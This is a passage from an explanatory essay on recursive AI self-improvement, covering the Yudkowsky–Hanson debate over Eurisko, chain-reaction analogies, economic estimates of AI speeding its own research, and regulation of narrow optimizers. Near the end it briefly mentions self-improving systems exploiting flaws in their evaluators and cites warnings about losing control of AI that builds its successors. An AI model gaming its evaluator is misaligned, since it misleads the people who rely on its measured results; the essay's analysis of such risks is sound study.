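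He gave a numerical example of a weak loop. An optimizing compiler rewrites other programs to do the same job faster, and a programmer can also run it on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to look for more optimizations. The total gain then rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. This is the first model with a *k* of 0.2.

Yudkowsky compared Eurisko to an investor whose bonds pay so little interest that it buys few new bonds. He also proposed testing for a strong loop by giving the investor extra money and seeing whether the investor's income keeps growing faster as a result. The equivalent for Eurisko would be to add good heuristics and count how many more it then discovers. Lenat's second run came close to this, but he gave Eurisko the same task as before.

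In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky claimed more generally that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode when it works on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. The first model gives this some support, because only a *k* very close to 1 produces steady gains, but it assumes that *k* never changes. In Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts, the loop is strong at first and weakens later, so the system neither flatlines immediately nor explodes.

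Yudkowsky later described a middle case, in which *k* is slightly above 1. This would produce roughly exponential growth, like that of the world economy over many decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributed this view of AI progress to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.

### What a stalled pile of uranium can tell us

In the same paper, Yudkowsky took *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. His example was the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and after each step the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the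 number would keep climbing. With a *k* of only 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

Someone watching only the instruments on Fermi's reactor would have seen a series of plateaus and might have expected another. Fermi knew that the reaction would not level off again because he understood uranium and neutrons. Yudkowsky's point was that nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a similar prediction about AI, not that AI would behave like uranium. On this reasoning, Eurisko's stall shows that its own loop was weak, but it is poor evidence either that stronger loops would stall or that they would run away.

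Yudkowsky needed other evidence for that, and he set out arguments on both sides. One argument for a low *k* is that search spaces are so large that returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. Suppose a million hours of work produces 13.8 points of improvement (the natural logarithm of a million), and each point is worth another hour of work. Those extra 13.8 hours add only about 0.00001 points, so the loop stops almost at once.

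The opposing argument draws on human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from earlier apes, which suggests that large gains in intelligence need not become enormously harder to find. Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was greatly oversimplified. The evidence also comes from brains and natural selection, so it is unclear how much it applies to programs like Eurisko.

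The pile also shows why the time per round matters. A small share of its neutrons were delayed, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

Ord makes the same point about AI. If each doubling of computer speed halved the time needed for the next, and the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would take four years. But if every round needs some minimum time, for example to train a model or manufacture a chip, only a finite number of rounds fits into any period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite at a definite date. Ord considers this the default case for a very strong loop, because the time per round is highly unlikely to shrink to almost nothing.

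### Hanson's defence of Lenat

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky had overlooked Lenat's own explanation for Eurisko's stall. In *I Heart CYC*, also from 1 December 2008, Hanson pointed out that Lenat had built Cyc because of that explanation. He argued that anyone who considered Eurisko the best self-improving program ever written should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it.

Hanson understood the lesson to be that researchers had overrated architecture (the design of a program's learning and reasoning machinery), and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If this is right, a program that rewrites its own architecture has less to gain, and a sudden explosion in its abilities is less likely. Hanson also took Cyc's slow progress as a sign that human-level AI was not close.

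Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier essays. Hanson took their main relevant point to be that generating specific knowledge from general principles works much better than telling a system one fact after another. He doubted that Lenat would have disagreed.

The two explanations correspond roughly to the two models. Yudkowsky argues that Eurisko's loop was too weak because each change did little to improve the next. Hanson's explanation is closer to a bottleneck, in which only people could supply the missing knowledge and did so slowly.

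Later developments support parts of both positions. Language models contain far more knowledge than any earlier program, which has made them useful for proposing changes to code, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. But that knowledge came from ordinary text and code that nobody had first translated into logic. Hanson predicted this source poorly, since he had expected programs to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing.

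### Economic estimates for present AI research

Economists have recently tried to measure the loop in AI research instead of arguing from old programs. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of innovation, in which new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required increasing research effort. Studies that leave out AI's own contribution to the research have found the same pattern in software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that contribution to the model.

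They ask whether this loop could produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the percentage growth rate rises even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **Return to research:** how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
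- **Effect of AI on research:** how much research effort rises when AI becomes one unit more capable.
- **Effect of algorithms on AI:** how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They estimate this at 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

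Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over the previous 16 points on the index, that is a gain of about 9% per point, so the loop is not yet strong enough. They add that the figure has probably been rising.

This threshold is much stricter than a *k* of 1 in the first model. Suppose an AI system's ability goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 in successive years. Its yearly gains grow from 3 points to 5 and then 7. But its ability first quadruples, then increases 2.25-fold and then 1.8-fold, so its percentage growth rate is falling. The system fails the economists' test although it has not stalled.

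The result also depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that number and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which their 9% would exceed. But they think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

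The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, comes closer to the kind of record that Eurisko lacks. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% of extra speed, though METR considered the number very uncertain. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours. AI agents had contributed little. If they begin to contribute more, a fall in the hours needed for each 1% would be direct evidence that AI is making this research easier.

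### How far the old cases carry over

Two cases are weak evidence. Even if half of all self-improving designs could run away, two chosen at random would both stall a quarter of the time. Standard genetic programming also never tried to improve its own procedure. That leaves at most one early test of a self-improving loop at any scale, and Eurisko's author interrupted it and left an incomplete record.

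Eurisko's computers were also very weak by later standards, but it's hard to say how much this mattered. More computing power allows more rounds and more candidates in each round, but it doesn't necessarily raise *k*. If every useful discovery takes ten times as many tests as the last one, a computer a thousand times as fast will find only three more. If each takes only slightly more tests than the last, the same computer might keep making discoveries for a very long time.

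The most important difference from the earlier systems is probably that language models bring prior knowledge to a search. This knowledge removes one cause of the old stalls, which was that changes made without understanding very rarely helped.

However, removing one cause of a stall may only expose another. The Darwin Gödel Machine used language models with extensive knowledge of programming, but agents that performed better did not make better edits.

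Other problems seen in the old systems remain, including exploiting flaws in the evaluator and the large amount of computation needed to judge new search rules. The early cases are useful mainly as a guide to such problems. They provide little evidence about how strong the self-improvement loop would be in a system with more knowledge and better hardware.

### Rules that exempt narrow systems

Some proposals for regulating AI would treat narrow systems differently from general ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for instance, has proposed restricting systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, while leaving narrow ones unrestricted. Eurisko may seem to support such an exemption, because it worked in one field at a time, tried to improve itself and didn't get very far.

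But Eurisko is evidence only about optimizers that improve themselves. Many narrow optimizers improve things that people and other systems use, such as chips, code or the training of AI models. These optimizers can contribute to a larger cycle of improvement without improving themselves.

A small contribution from a narrow program matters most when the larger loop of improvement is already close to sustaining itself. Suppose an AI company's whole research effort, including its people, computers and AI systems, has a *k* of 0.8, so that an initial improvement of 10 points leads to a total of 50. If the company buys a narrow program that speeds up its training code and raises *k* to 0.9, the total doubles to 100, even though the program itself never improves. If the program instead raised *k* from 0.95 to 1, the total would have no limit.

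These numbers are again only illustrations, and a real tool's contribution may be negligible. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, shortened Gemini's training by just 1%. A bottleneck limits how much a narrow tool can improve the larger loop, just as it limits how much an optimizer can improve itself.

The contribution of computing tools to chip progress can be hard to judge, even for people who know the industry. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that progress would hardly slow down if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, with the doubling time for computing power going from 18 months to perhaps 19. A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, because engineers relied so much on simulation that he thought chip design time depended closely on the available computing power. Developing manufacturing processes also required physical experiments, and much of that work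 would not go faster with better computers. So a narrow design tool could help greatly with one stage of the work and much less with the next.

Cunningham and colleagues' model raises a more basic problem for an exemption based on generality. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration of algorithms, so AI systems could drive this acceleration without being good at much else. Progress might then be very fast in work computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, and slow elsewhere.

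Their category covers more than programs like Eurisko or a circuit designer. It could include systems that write and test many kinds of code, which a regulator might not consider narrow. They also note that progress in narrow tasks could lead to broader abilities, for example if a system optimizing for benchmarks discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

There are still good reasons not to regulate every optimizer. A program that designs lenses contributes almost nothing to AI research. If the rules applied to any program that contributes to AI research, they would also cover compilers and ordinary chip-design software. It might be more workable to regulate optimizers based on what their results are used for and how much they speed up the development of more capable AI. This would exempt the lens program but could cover an equally narrow program that rewrites an AI company's training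 code.

Another approach is to regulate the whole research process rather than individual tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, people may be more likely to lose control of them, and securing and monitoring the systems will matter more. Ord lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, including careful monitoring, human control, a monthly limit on capability gains, and compulsory pauses at certain levels. A monthly limit would apply whether the gains came from one general system or a hundred narrow ones.

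Either approach would require information that outsiders mostly don't have. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes into running AI models as researchers.
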